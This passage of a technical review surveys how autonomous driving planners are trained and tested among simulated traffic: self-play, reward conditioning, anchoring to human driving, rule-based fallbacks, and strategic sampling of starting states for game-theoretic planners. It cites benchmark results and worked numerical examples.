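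IDM traffic can also make a planner look worse than it is. In the standard scenes, switching to SMART traffic lowered scores less, and sometimes raised them, when the ego vehicle was changing lanes or starting a turn. SMART cars adjust to an ego vehicle beside them, whereas an IDM car carries on until the two are in the same lane. The IDM planner's score rose by up to 12% in such scenes, because with IDM traffic the planner and the other cars had been unable to detect each other until they shared a lane.

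SMART's own errors may account for part of the losses. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) ran a SMART model on Waymo recordings and found a collision rate of 17%. The rate was 6% for a version trained further on its own rollouts. nuPlan penalises a planner only for collisions that count as its fault, which reduces the effect of SMART's errors on the comparison but does not eliminate it.

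### BehaviorBench

Hagedorn and colleagues compared two kinds of traffic, while BehaviorBench, the test suite that Distelzweig and colleagues built in PufferDrive, has eight. These include the already familiar IDM cars, SMART cars and log replay, as well as cars driven by a self-play policy. The team trained that policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a simple reward for reaching the goal safely.

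The other four come from a single network with adjustable driving styles. Each car draws ten reward weights at random at the start of an episode, whereas in ordinary self-play every car has the same reward. The network receives each car's weights as part of its input, so it learns to drive under many different priorities. This technique, *reward conditioning*, comes from Gigaflow, the self-play system that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Distelzweig and colleagues fixed the weights after training to obtain aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, then mixed the three to make an eighth type.

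The evaluation uses two sets of 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, one sampled uniformly at random and the other made up of the scenes with the highest interactivity scores. The interactivity score is based on features such as crossing paths and short times to collision. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, with half of the points for alignment with the lane and the rest for staying centred and for comfort.

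Five planners took the test: IDM, PDM, SMART, the PPO self-play planner, and a combination of PDM and PPO. Their average scores on the interactive scenes were:

| Traffic | IDM | PDM | SMART | PPO (self-play) | PDM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (self-play) | 20.61 | 29.23 | 33.84 | 59.45 | 73.98 |
| SMART | 15.74 | 30.44 | 36.76 | 47.23 | 62.90 |
| Aggressive | 11.22 | 20.76 | 23.68 | 46.47 | 53.21 |
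| IDM | 15.11 | 24.11 | 28.13 | 45.08 | 57.10 |
| Normal | 7.95 | 14.02 | 18.77 | 42.57 | 46.98 |
| Mixed styles | 7.76 | 12.69 | 14.92 | 42.57 | 44.88 |
| Cautious | 5.36 | 8.42 | 9.96 | 40.14 | 39.10 |
| Log replay | 12.17 | 20.68 | 38.29 | 37.07 | 52.37 |

The self-play planner scored 59.45 among other self-play cars, 45.08 among IDM cars and 37.07 against log replay. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it has overfitted to its training partners. Its at-fault collision rate supports this conclusion, since it was lowest among self-play cars, clearly higher with every other kind of traffic and highest against log replay.

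The 14-point drop from self-play traffic to IDM traffic may overstate how much the planner relies on being among cars that drive as it does. The IDM, PDM and SMART planners had never trained with self-play cars but also scored five to six points higher among them than among IDM cars, so self-play traffic seems to be easier for all the planners. That leaves about nine points that could reflect the planner's reliance on similar cars.

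Log replay results need a similar correction. If the ego vehicle arrives a second earlier than the recorded driver did, a replayed car may drive into it, so the test itself causes some of the collisions. SMART was the only planner that got its best results against replay. It learned from human recordings, so it probably stays closer to where the recorded car was and blocks the replayed cars less often.

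Even with these losses, the self-play planner beat the IDM, PDM and SMART planners on interactive scenes in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. The exception was log replay, where SMART led by about one point, well within the variation between training runs. On these scenes, self-play training still worked better than rules or imitation, even though the planner had overfitted. Its advantage was smaller on the random scenes, where PDM beat it in IDM, SMART, self-play and replayed traffic but lost to it among the styled cars. The self-play planner's scores ranged from 64.64 in self-play traffic to 52.31 among cautious cars, which often block the road.

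More self-play training did not help. Distelzweig and colleagues continued it for 10¹¹ agent steps (one step by one car) and tested the planner along the way. Its at-fault collision rate stayed near zero among copies of itself, but among IDM cars it was about ten times higher and showed no steady improvement. Adding comfort and lane-keeping to the reward widened the gap. These results are consistent with the planner lacking experience of other kinds of driver, since more self-play only adds encounters with the same one.

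### Evidence that self-play can transfer

Gigaflow's results look very different. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained one policy on eight synthetic maps, with up to 150 road users given random starting positions and destinations. Each road user had its own reward weights and could not observe the others' weights or destinations. Some cars drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy therefore could not rely on other road users following any one convention. Training covered more than a trillion steps and 1.6 billion kilometres of driving.

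Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised planners on nuPlan, Waymax (a simulator based on Waymo recordings) and CARLA (a simulator with hand-designed traffic scenes). It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. By the team's own analysis, nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise. In four others, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving. In the remaining two, another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

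The scenes in both nuPlan and Waymax start from human recordings, but variants of IDM drive the other cars. The tests therefore show transfer from self-play to rule-based traffic, although the paper describes them as driving among human drivers. This is still important evidence, because the BehaviorBench planner failed to make the same transfer. Gigaflow trained for at least ten times as many steps, randomised the reward weights, distorted its maps and added noise to what the cars observed. Because it changed all of these together, we cannot tell from the benchmark results which mattered most.

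*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests shared habits more directly with NOMAD, a method for moving a planner to a new city. The team began with a policy that imitated drivers in Boston, then trained it by self-play on maps of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. A simple generator supplied starting positions and goals, using only the map, speed limits and traffic density. A penalty kept the policy close to the Boston imitator. In simulated Singapore traffic, the share of cars that reached their goals rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training the team selected.

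The team repeated the training with five random seeds and let the resulting policies drive together, a test known as *cross-play*. Mixed groups did no worse than groups from a single run. In Singapore, their success rates differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at every stage tested. Mixed groups would have done worse if each run had developed a private convention.

When the other cars replayed their recordings instead, NOMAD's success rate fell but stayed far above that of the original Boston policy. Wang and colleagues think some merges and yields worked in self-play only because the other driver reciprocated. The ego vehicle's driving also looked more human among replayed cars, perhaps because human-like traffic leaves it fewer unusual options.

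Cross-play is a weak test of how a planner will cope with people. All five policies had the same human prior, reward and training maps, and differed only in their random seeds. The team attributes the policies' compatibility to the human prior. Most of NOMAD's improvement came from keeping cars on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36% of episodes to 0.9%, while collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

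Another comparison shows how the choice of test traffic can hide the benefit of self-play. In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV trained a planner by reinforcement learning in scenes from nuPlan. Half of the scenes used IDM traffic and half used log replay, and a few of the cars ahead of the ego vehicle braked hard without warning. For self-play, the policy under training also drove up to ten of the other vehicles. The version without self-play averaged 93.01 over six nuPlan tests, and the best self-play version averaged 93.11. Three self-play versions with added disturbances averaged between 92.2 and 92.4.

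The Xiaomi team attributes the 0.1-point difference to the benchmark, where the other vehicles follow either IDM or their recordings, so better interaction does not raise the score. The two versions also differed in the number of simulated worlds and training updates, so such a small gap is weak evidence for or against self-play. The team nevertheless uses self-play for the planner in its small fleet of real cars. It has demonstrated the planner on a crowded urban road but has published no failure rates from the road that would show whether self-play helped there. Rowe and colleagues found a clearer gain from self-play on HUGSIM, where some vehicles act aggressively.

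### Varying the driving styles

If a planner relies on how its partners behave, an obvious remedy is to vary their behavior. Reward conditioning does this with a single network that can drive every car. When Distelzweig and colleagues put the aggressive, normal and cautious policies in the ego vehicle among IDM cars, the aggressive one collided most often and the normal one gave the smoothest ride. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, also used reward conditioning to obtain varied driving, although their policies fell short of Gigaflow's benchmark results.

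The network has to learn many driving styles at once, which can make it worse at normal driving. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, tried a small version of Gigaflow's method with three adjustable reward weights. After 1.5 billion steps, it scored 94.70% on Waymo scenes, against 99.29% for plain self-play. It reached its goals less often (96.6% against 99.6%) and collided more than twice as often (4.6% against 1.9%). Gigaflow had more than 600 times as much training, which may be enough to make up the difference. Distelzweig and colleagues also point out that engineers have to decide how widely each weight should vary, though they no longer have to tune a single reward.

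Marvi and colleagues propose a different source of variety. In each episode, half of the cars earn extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours more uncertain. The program measures a car's uncertainty by running its network five times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. The reward depends on the increase in uncertainty, so a car gains nothing by driving up to a neighbour that is already uncertain. As the ordinary cars learn to handle the disruptive ones, the disruptive cars must find new ways to make them uncertain.

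This policy scored 99.41% on Waymo scenes, slightly above plain self-play. With replayed traffic and no further training, it scored 99.12% on nuPlan and 82.39% on Argoverse 2, compared with 97.97% and 78.03% for plain self-play. However, its collision rate was almost the same as plain self-play's on nuPlan (9.53% compared with 9.61%) and higher on Waymo (2.25% compared with 1.92%). These rates also seem hard to reconcile with the scores, which are supposed to count only runs without a collision. The method seems to help cars reach their goals in unfamiliar places, but there is little evidence that it makes them safer among unfamiliar drivers.

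### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Random reward weights make simulated drivers more varied, but don't ensure that they drive like people. NOMAD addresses this by penalizing the policy for moving away from the imitation policy. When Wang and colleagues trained in Singapore by self-play alone, the success rate reached 99%, but the realism score stayed between 0.65 and 0.70. With the penalty, the realism score was about 0.76.

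SPACeR, the method of Chang and colleagues, anchors self-play to a large model of human traffic. The model has already learned from recordings, and at each step it gives a probability for every movement a car could make. Training then maximises

task reward + α log π_ref(a | s) − β D(π, π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref the human model, a the chosen movement and s the state. The middle term rewards movements that the human model considers likely. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's whole distribution of movements differs from the model's. The constants α and β set the strength of each term. Because the model can judge any state, it also guides the policy in situations that no recorded driver was in.

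On Waymo scenes, SPACeR raised the realism score from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. An earlier method, which anchors self-play to a small imitation policy, reached 0.716, and the best pure imitation model reached 0.766. Most of SPACeR's gain came from the divergence term. Rewarding likely movements without that term gave 0.69, slightly worse than plain self-play, probably because human drivers do many different things in the same situation and this reward pushes the policy towards the most common one. The finished policy is small enough to simulate 212 scenes a second, compared with 22.5 for the imitation models.

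The anchor needs human recordings and a trained reference model, and each SPACeR run took one to two days on one processor. In NOMAD, a stronger anchor penalty made driving more realistic but reduced the success rate. *TerraZero* similarly objects that the earlier method ties the policy to the recorded range of behaviour and prevents self-play from exploring beyond it.

A realism score is also indirect evidence of safety among people. It measures how closely simulated driving matches recordings, and Chang and colleagues show that a car can lose points for going straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park. They also used SPACeR cars as test traffic for 38 planners. The planners' scores in this traffic correlated less with their log-replay scores than their scores in traffic driven by an imitation model did. The researchers take this as a sign that their cars react more realistically,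 but a low correlation with log replay could have other causes. A better test would be to train one planner among anchored cars and another among ordinary self-play cars, then compare them in traffic new to both.

### Combining rules with a learned planner

Distelzweig and colleagues restrict when the self-play planner may act instead of changing the training traffic. Their PDM+PPO planner generates and scores PDM's 15 trajectories, and the car follows the best one if any scores above zero. If all of them score zero, because each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the PPO policy takes over. The planner then simulates several of the policy's highest-ranked actions for one second and picks the one with the best score.

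This planner scored highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of scene set and traffic. The exception was interactive scenes with cautious cars, where the plain self-play planner beat it by about one point. On nuPlan's standard scenes it scored 92.49, against 92.13 for PDM and 67.24 for PPO alone, which drove uncomfortably and left too little time to avoid a collision. The combination takes much less compute than training on Gigaflow's scale.

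Adding the rules improved driving with every kind of traffic except the cautious cars, but it did not make the planner less dependent on the kind of traffic. On interactive scenes, PDM+PPO fell from 73.98 among self-play cars to 57.10 among IDM cars, a slightly larger drop than PPO alone had. The combined planner still relies on the learned policy in the scenes where interaction matters most. Its checks are also based on other road users keeping their current velocity, so they don't account for a driver who will refuse to give way or one who would have made room.

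### Robots among people

Pedestrians raise the same problem for delivery robots and other machines that move through crowds. Many crowd simulators use reciprocal collision avoidance, in which each of two agents makes half of the sideways movement needed to pass. Suppose a robot and a person need another 60 centimetres of clearance. The simulated person moves 30 centimetres and leaves the rest to the robot. If the robot keeps straight on, the person covers half of the remaining distance with each step, and after a few steps has done nearly all the avoiding. A robot trained in this crowd can learn that heading straight at people is safe and quick, but a real person looking at a phone will not move out of its way.

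Log replay, which BehaviorBench and the Xiaomi team's training both use for pedestrians, has the opposite fault. A robot that learns only from pedestrians who never give way may wait for a clear path, which may never appear in a dense crowd. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Mixing the two kinds of pedestrian would at least stop the robot from relying on either behavior, but real people also slow down, hesitate and change their minds in response to the robot.

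Self-play can produce pedestrians that react. Gigaflow uses one policy for pedestrians, cyclists and cars, but *SHRED* (2026) points out that they also share the same bicycle-like motion, which suits pedestrians badly. SHRED trains the three groups together and gives each its own dynamics, rewards and goals. SPACeR's anchor raised realism for pedestrians and cyclists from 0.648 to 0.729, a larger gain than for cars, and without the divergence term the score fell to 0.607. Chang and colleagues caution that the score was designed for vehicles and ignores whether people keep to the sidewalk or use a crosswalk. Their tests and Gigaflow's were entirely in simulation, so they cannot show how a real crowd would respond to a planner trained among these pedestrians.

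## Sampling starting states from which agents can affect each other

Even with realistic simulated drivers, most pairs of cars placed at random on a long road will not come near each other in a short episode. One form of strategic sampling therefore draws starting states only from the *interaction region*, the set of joint states from which the agents can affect each other's best actions before the episode ends.

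Kim and colleagues recommend sampling starting states from which the cars can affect each other when training Implicit Game-Theoretic MPC, their two-car planner with a learned value function. Each training example requires solving a game, which can take seconds or minutes, so a starting state from which the network learns nothing wastes that time.

### The games behind the training data

In each game, both cars choose a sequence of control inputs for the whole episode. Write u¹ and u² for the two sequences, z₀ for the joint starting state and J¹ and J² for the two cars' costs. Shared constraints, C(u¹, u², z₀) ≤ 0, keep the cars a minimum distance apart. A pair of plans (u¹*, u²*) is a *generalised Nash equilibrium* if it satisfies the constraints and

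J¹(u¹*, u²*, z₀) ≤ J¹(u¹, u²*, z₀) for every u¹ that is feasible alongside u²*

with the same condition for car 2, so that neither car gains by changing only its own plan. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium problem, each player has a fixed set of permitted choices. The generalised version covers games in which that set depends on what the other players choose, which *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) gives as the normal situation for robots that share a workspace.

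Suppose two cars reach a narrow crossing together. Going first causes no delay, waiting causes a three-second delay, and the constraints forbid both cars from going at once. If car 1 goes, car 2 can only wait, and neither can do better by changing only its own action, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse order is also an equilibrium. Both cars waiting is not an equilibrium, because either could save three seconds by going.

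In *Towards Scalable Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving*, a dissertation that extends the method, Kim (2026) specifies that these equilibria are *open-loop*. Each car commits at the start to a timed sequence of inputs rather than a rule for reacting to the other car.

To build the racing dataset, Kim and colleagues sample each car's speed, heading, and position along and across the track. A numerical solver then looks for an equilibrium over the next 2.5 seconds. Each car's reward is its final progress along the track minus its opponent's. If one car ends two metres ahead, the solution gives one training example with a reward of +2 and another, from the opponent's point of view, with a reward of −2. At the intersection, the games last 20 seconds and both cars receive their combined progress as the reward. If the solver finds no equilibrium because a collision is unavoidable,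 the researchers keep the starting state and give it a low reward.

A small two-layer network then learns to predict the reward, and the optimiser uses the prediction to evaluate the final state of each candidate plan. The plans cover only one second, in ten steps.

### The case for restricting the starting states

Kim and colleagues cite distribution shift as the reason to choose starting states carefully. Sampling every possible state is impractical because the joint state in the race consists of eight numbers, and trying ten values of each would require 100 million games. Their racing dataset has about 1,800 samples, which is between the 256 points of a grid with two values per number and the 6,561 points of a grid with three.

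The games are also slow to solve. *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (Zhu and Borrelli, 2024), which describes the solver for the racing games, reports solve times of up to two minutes for some games between full-size racing cars. One intersection game in the dissertation took 14.4 seconds. At that rate, 16,000 games would take 64 hours on one machine.

Kim and colleagues propose choosing starting states using what engineers already know about the situations the planner will face. Two racing cars that are far apart, for example, have no reason to adjust to each other. The researchers therefore conclude that sampling from starts where interaction is possible "will be sufficient in capturing the interactive behavior".

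An invented example shows how much this could save. Let the gap between two cars be uniformly distributed from 0 to 100 metres. The cars can approach each other at no more than 4 metres per second, a game lasts 2.5 seconds, and the cars affect each other only if they could come within a safety distance of 5 metres. The largest gap that allows interaction is then

5 + 4 × 2.5 = 15 metres

so only 15% of uniform draws are useful. Out of 1,800 games, 270 would contain a possible interaction. Drawing all the gaps from 0 to 15 metres would give the network almost seven times as many useful examples for the same computing time.

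If real cars sometimes close at 8 metres per second, perhaps because one brakes hard for a bend, the limit rises to 25 metres. The training set has no samples between 15 and 25 metres, which is 40% of the range in which the cars can interact. Uniform sampling would have covered those distances, though thinly. The table compares three rules with the same budget of 1,800 games.

| Gaps in the training set | Samples per metre, 0 to 15 m | Samples per metre, 15 to 25 m |
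|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 m | 18 | 18 |
| 0 to 15 m | 120 | 0 |
| 0 to 25 m | 72 | 72 |

Drawing from the wider range of 0 to 25 metres still gives four times the density of uniform sampling, and it includes starting states that a narrower range would miss if the guess about closing speed were too low. An engineer who is unsure of the limit should therefore set it generously, because a moderate overestimate loses much less density than restricting the range gains.

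The length of the game matters as much as the speed. If the games in the example lasted 20 seconds, cars up to 85 metres apart could interact, and restricting the gap would save very little. In Kim and colleagues' intersection games, which do last 20 seconds, knowing which routes conflict is more useful than knowing the distance between the cars. The researchers left out pairs of routes on which the cars do not affect each other, such as two right turns, and sorted the rest into eight types of encounter, each with its own network and about 2,000 samples.

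### What the experiments measured

In the racing tests, a car faced an opponent whose target speeds were 10% lower. Each car used either the learned value function or a simple one that rewards its lead over the other car at the end of the one-second plan. The researchers tested each combination of value functions from 100 starting states.

When both cars used the simple function, the faster car won about half of the races. When only the faster car used the learned function, it won every race, by 8.1 car lengths on average. When only the slower car used it, the slower car won every race, by 1.4 lengths on average. When both used it, the faster car finished about 6.5 lengths ahead on average. The learned function therefore more than made up for a 10% difference in speed, at least on this one track with nearly correct forecasts of the opponent's movements.

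The intersection tests used 100 starts for each type of encounter, and both cars always used the same kind of value function. A run counts as feasible if the optimiser always finds a plan that satisfies the constraints, so the emergency braking controller is never needed. No run with the learned value function ended in gridlock, where both cars have stopped and neither can continue.

| Encounter | Feasible, simple function | Feasible, learned function | Gridlock, simple function |
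|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, and a left turn into the same exit | 25% | 99% | 6% |
| Left turns from neighbouring roads | 1% | 97% | 80% |
| Both straight, on crossing roads | 37% | 100% | 22% |
| Left turn and right turn into the same exit | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Straight, and a right turn into the same exit | 93% | 99% | 1% |
| Straight, and a left turn from the side across its path | 0% | 99% | 43% |
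| Left turns from opposite roads | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Left turn across an oncoming car | 1% | 98% | 57% |

The last row shows the unprotected left turn. With the simple function, both cars try to make progress and detect the conflict too late to resolve it. With the learned function, one of them slows down several seconds earlier. In the two encounters that involve a right turn, the simple function works nearly as well as the learned one.

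The simple planner's results are this poor partly because it plans only one second ahead. In the dissertation, Kim lengthened its horizon for one encounter. Plans of up to four seconds still ended in deadlock, but with ten seconds the cars got through, although they crossed in a different order from the equilibrium solution and the optimisation took more computing time. Planning with the learned function is also slow. The optimiser needed between 0.06 and 0.10 seconds per plan on average, which is most or all of the 0.1 seconds available.

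Neither the paper nor the dissertation chapter compares different ways of choosing starting states. Their results show what a learned value function adds to a short-horizon planner, but don't isolate the effect of strategic sampling. Measuring that effect would require solving the same number of games from uniform starts and from interacting starts, training a network on each set, and testing both networks on the same encounters. Zhang and colleagues' drone-landing experiment compared sampling rules in this way, but it involved only one agent.

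The test starts also came from the interaction region. At the intersection, both cars began at rest somewhere in the first half of the approach, and the researchers chose zero speed to make the cars interact. Tests like these cannot show whether the network gives sensible values when the cars are too far apart to affect each other.

### Whether interacting starts are enough

That last point matters for the claim that it is enough to train from starting states in which agents can affect each other. On the road, the network receives the predicted end states of the plans the optimiser is evaluating, not starting states, and some of these end states may lie outside the region from which the training starts were sampled.

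In the invented example, suppose the training gaps run from 0 to 15 metres and the opponent is now 30 metres ahead. The gap can shrink by at most 4 metres within a one-second plan, so every state the optimiser evaluates has a gap of at least 26 metres, well outside the training range. The correct value follows from the progress each car would make alone, but nothing in the training data constrains the network to predict that value.

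The optimiser can make such errors worse because it searches for the end state with the highest predicted value. Suppose two end states have true values of 3.0 and 3.2, but the network predicts 3.5 and 3.1. The optimiser picks the first, which is worse. With many end states to choose from, it tends to pick one whose value the network has overestimated.

Interacting starts may well be enough for the planner to learn how cars interact, but it must also learn when they don't. Adding a modest number of starts with the cars far apart would provide examples of this. These examples take little compute, because an ordinary optimiser can plan for each car separately without solving a game. Alternatively, the planner could switch to the simple value function whenever the predicted gap exceeds the limit. Kim and colleagues report no test of either remedy.

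*Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) describes a planner that avoids unfamiliar end states by requiring each new plan to end in a joint state stored from an earlier successful run. The rest of each run is also stored, so the stored data give a feasible way to finish from that state and each player's cost for doing so. The planner therefore doesn't need a network to estimate the state's value. The restriction suits a task that the same agents repeat. In open traffic, the planner could only aim for situations it had already been through, and the stored continuation would depend on the other agents cooperating again.

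The intersection tests depend on cooperation too. Both cars ran the same planner with the same value function, and they exchanged routes and planned movements without delay. The network had learned an order of passing from the equilibrium solutions, and both cars followed it, much like the conventions that agents develop in self-play.

Kim later tested one encounter in which the cars predicted each other's movement by assuming constant acceleration, instead of exchanging plans. The same car still went first. The dissertation also tests four cars at the intersection with the value function trained on pairs. They passed in the same order as in a jointly computed solution, but slightly more slowly, while the simple planner deadlocked. Both results are encouraging, but each comes from a single starting state, and every car still ran the same planner.

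A human driver may also have goals that the training game did not include. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) treats another driver's target lane and desired speed as unknowns that the planner must infer. These goals affect which starts belong in the training set, because a car in the next lane hardly matters unless it intends to cut in. If every simulated opponent keeps its lane, an engineer could reasonably exclude starts with a car in the next lane as non-interacting, and so remove the positions from which real drivers cut in.

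### Starts for which the solver finds no equilibrium

Some starting states make a collision unavoidable. Suppose a car is 7 metres behind a stationary one and approaches at 4 metres per second. It can brake at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs about 2.7 metres to stop, but it has only 2 metres before it violates the 5-metre safety distance, so no pair of plans satisfies the constraints.

Kim and colleagues consider it crucial to keep starts that have no solution and give them low rewards. Without them, the network would have to extrapolate from nearby starts that do have a solution. In a race, being close behind an opponent can be valuable because it may lead to an overtake, so the network could assign a high value to a position from which a crash is certain, and the optimiser would steer towards it.

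However, a solver can also fail on a start from which the cars could avoid colliding. Zhu and Borrelli tested their solver on 500 starts in which the cars did not overlap, were within 1.2 car lengths of each other and had speeds at most 25% apart. For games of 2.5 seconds, the solver found an equilibrium from over 85% of the starts when it used an approximate description of each car's position along the track. With the exact description, which becomes numerically unstable in tight bends, it found one from about 1%. The starts were the same and the two versions of the game are very similar, so most of the failures with the exact description were not caused by unavoidable collisions.

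With a more detailed car model, like the one in Kim and colleagues' races, the approximate description still more than tripled the number of solved games. On a hairpin bend of the Austin Formula 1 track, the solver succeeded in 77 of 100 cases. Some of the 23 failures may be true dead ends and others numerical problems, but the success rate isn't enough to tell them apart.

A false low reward teaches the network to avoid a safe position. These errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. With the exact description, most failures occurred at the entrance to a series of tight bends, so the network could learn that close racing there is always bad. Before assigning a low reward, an engineer could retry the solver from a different initial guess. The engineer could also run a separate optimisation to check whether any pair of plans satisfies the constraints, which is easier than finding an equilibrium.

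In *Learning Approximate Solutions to Multiparametric Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026) exclude infeasible cases from training, whereas Implicit Game-Theoretic MPC includes them. The difference makes sense because Bemporad and Tatarenko's network outputs the players' equilibrium decisions, and an infeasible case has none to learn. The network in Implicit Game-Theoretic MPC scores states that an optimiser might choose, so it needs examples of states to avoid.

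Bemporad and Tatarenko also point out that one case may have several equilibria, with no obvious rule for choosing which to put in the dataset. In the narrow crossing, suppose a car advances 20 metres if it goes first and 12 if it waits. If the solver returns each order half the time, a network trained on squared error will predict 16 metres, which is wrong for either order. This is less of a problem at Kim and colleagues' intersection, where the reward is the cars' combined progress and both plans come from one joint optimisation. In racing, Zhu and Borrelli found that two solvers sometimes reached different equilibria from the same start, although the same car finished ahead in all the pairs they examined.

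Bemporad and Tatarenko train the network without solved games. They use the Nikaido–Isoda function, which adds up how much each player could save by changing only its own decision. If both cars wait at the crossing, each could save three seconds, so the total is six. If one goes and the other waits, the total is zero, as it is at every equilibrium. Training pushes this total towards zero and only requires computing one player's best response at a time. The network can settle on either order of passing instead of averaging the two.

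### Spreading the samples evenly

After choosing a range of starting states, engineers still have to choose points within it. Independent random draws leave clusters and gaps. Bemporad and Tatarenko use *Latin hypercube sampling*, a standard way of spreading points more evenly. To draw 100 samples, the method divides the range of each variable into 100 equal slices and draws one value from each slice. It then combines the values of the different variables at random to form the samples.

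In the invented example, this puts one sample in each metre of gap from 0 to 100, so exactly 15 of the 100 samples fall within the interaction region. Random draws also give 15 on average, but the number would often be as low as 11 or as high as 19. Spreading the samples evenly removes this variation but doesn't raise the share of useful starts, and the variation matters much less with 1,800 samples.

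The guarantee also applies only to each variable separately. If the samples vary the closing speed as well as the gap, all 15 of the close starts could happen to have low closing speeds. Interaction depends on combinations of variables, so a sample spread evenly over each variable can still miss the combinations that produce it.

Coverage quickly gets harder as the number of variables grows. In one set of randomly generated four-player games, Bemporad and Tatarenko increased the number of variables describing each case from two to four. The average squared distance between the network's decisions and the players' best responses rose from 0.06 to 0.32, even though they doubled the training samples from 2,000 to 4,000. These were abstract games with quadratic costs, and the paper does not compare Latin hypercube sampling with random draws. For traffic, the most sensible approach would be to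 find the interaction region first and spread the samples evenly inside it.

### Computing the interaction region

A limit on the distance between cars is easy to apply but doesn't account for where they are heading. Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues (2023), in *Local Non-Cooperative Games with Principled Player Selection for Scalable Motion Planning*, looked for better measures of how strongly agents affect each other. The computation needed to solve a game grows with the cube of the number of agents, so they wanted a robot in a crowd to include only the agents that matter in its game.

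One of their scores comes from *control barrier functions*, a tool for keeping a system within safe limits. For two agents at distance d with a safety radius R, let h = d² − R². The score is

h′ + κh

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and κ is a positive constant. A low score means that the agents are close, approaching quickly, or both. Take R = 5 metres and κ = 1 per second. A car 12 metres away that moves in parallel with the ego vehicle scores 144 − 25 = 119. A car 20 metres away that approaches at 8 metres per second has h = 375 and h′ = −320, so it scores 55. The more distant car matters more, while a rule based on distance would choose the other one.

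Another score estimates how much a change in one agent's action would alter the other's best action. This is very close to the definition of interaction, but computing it requires knowing the agents' cost functions and dynamics. Chahine and colleagues found the barrier functions effective for choosing which agents to include. They add that the nearest agents are generally the most important on roads, where lanes and traffic rules constrain everyone, so choosing the nearest agents may be less of a disadvantage there than among flying drones. An engineer could also use these scores to accept or reject random starting states, though the researchers did not try this. Similar scores can be used to find interactive scenes in recorded traffic.

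*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* uses the agents' physical limits to compute a whole region of starting states. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) presents it as a game in which the ego vehicle tries to avoid a collision and the other car tries to cause one. For each starting state, the calculation finds how close the cars get if both play perfectly. The region contains the states where that distance is below the collision limit, which means the other car can force a crash.

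The states from which an opponent can force a crash are only part of the interaction region. In the invented example, two cars 14 metres apart may come too close if both drive carelessly, so each has a reason to consider the other, but the ego vehicle can easily prevent a collision. Computing the full region would require assuming that both cars try to approach each other. Training only on states where an opponent can force a crash would leave out most of the situations in which a good decision makes a difference.

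The size of the region also depends on how agile the engineer assumes the other car to be. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) models it as more agile than the ego vehicle, which enlarges the region and makes the planner more cautious. If the assumed car is less agile than real ones, the region is too small, as it was with the closing speed of 4 metres per second.

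Exact reachability calculations divide the state space into a grid, which in practice limits them to about five or six state variables. *MADR* (MPC-guided Adversarial DeepReach; Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to approximate the result for larger systems. It penalises the network wherever its values violate the equation that the true solution must satisfy. It also simulates many manoeuvres for one player against an opponent that follows the current network, then does the same with the roles reversed, and trains the network on the best outcomes it finds.

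One test of MADR was a pursuit game between two simulated robots, each with three state variables and a speed of 0.5 metres per second. A grid calculation, which was still possible for this game, showed that the pursuer could force a capture within three seconds from 7.51% of the measured volume. MADR estimated 7.82%, an earlier version without the simulated manoeuvres estimated 4.60%, and ISAACS, a method based on reinforcement learning, estimated 0.37%.

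The paper also reports an overlap of 0.997 between MADR's result and the true one, but this measure overstates how well all the methods find dangerous states. ISAACS scores 0.928 even though it misses nearly all of them. The scores match the overlap between the *safe* regions, which fill more than 90% of the volume. For the dangerous regions, the volumes alone imply an overlap of at most 0.96 for MADR and 0.05 for ISAACS. Training starts chosen from ISAACS's dangerous region would therefore leave out almost all of the truly dangerous states.

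Teoh and colleagues draw their training states uniformly and do not use the region to choose starts. Whether the region would be worth computing for that purpose depends on how long each game takes to solve. Training MADR on the two-robot problem took 3.6 hours, enough time to solve 900 intersection games at 14.4 seconds each. In the invented example, uniform sampling needs 12,000 games to obtain 1,800 useful ones, so avoiding the other 10,200 would save far more time than the training takes. But the 15-metre distance limit avoids the same games without that training. Computing a region is worthwhile where such a simple rule fails, for example when headings and speeds matter as much as distance.

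## Oversampling interactive or difficult scenes, and reweighting them

In simulation, engineers can restrict the starting states to those from which agents can affect each other. With recorded driving, they have a fixed set of scenes, most of which contain little interaction. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, looked through a random sample of Waymo's recordings. In about half of the sample, the automated vehicle was the only road user moving. In another quarter, other road users were not necessarily close enough to affect it.

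The usual remedy is *oversampling*, which means scoring every scene before training and drawing the high-scoring ones more often. The training mix then differs from real traffic, so engineers have to decide whether to correct for this by giving the oversampled scenes less weight.

### Scoring a scene from its recorded movements

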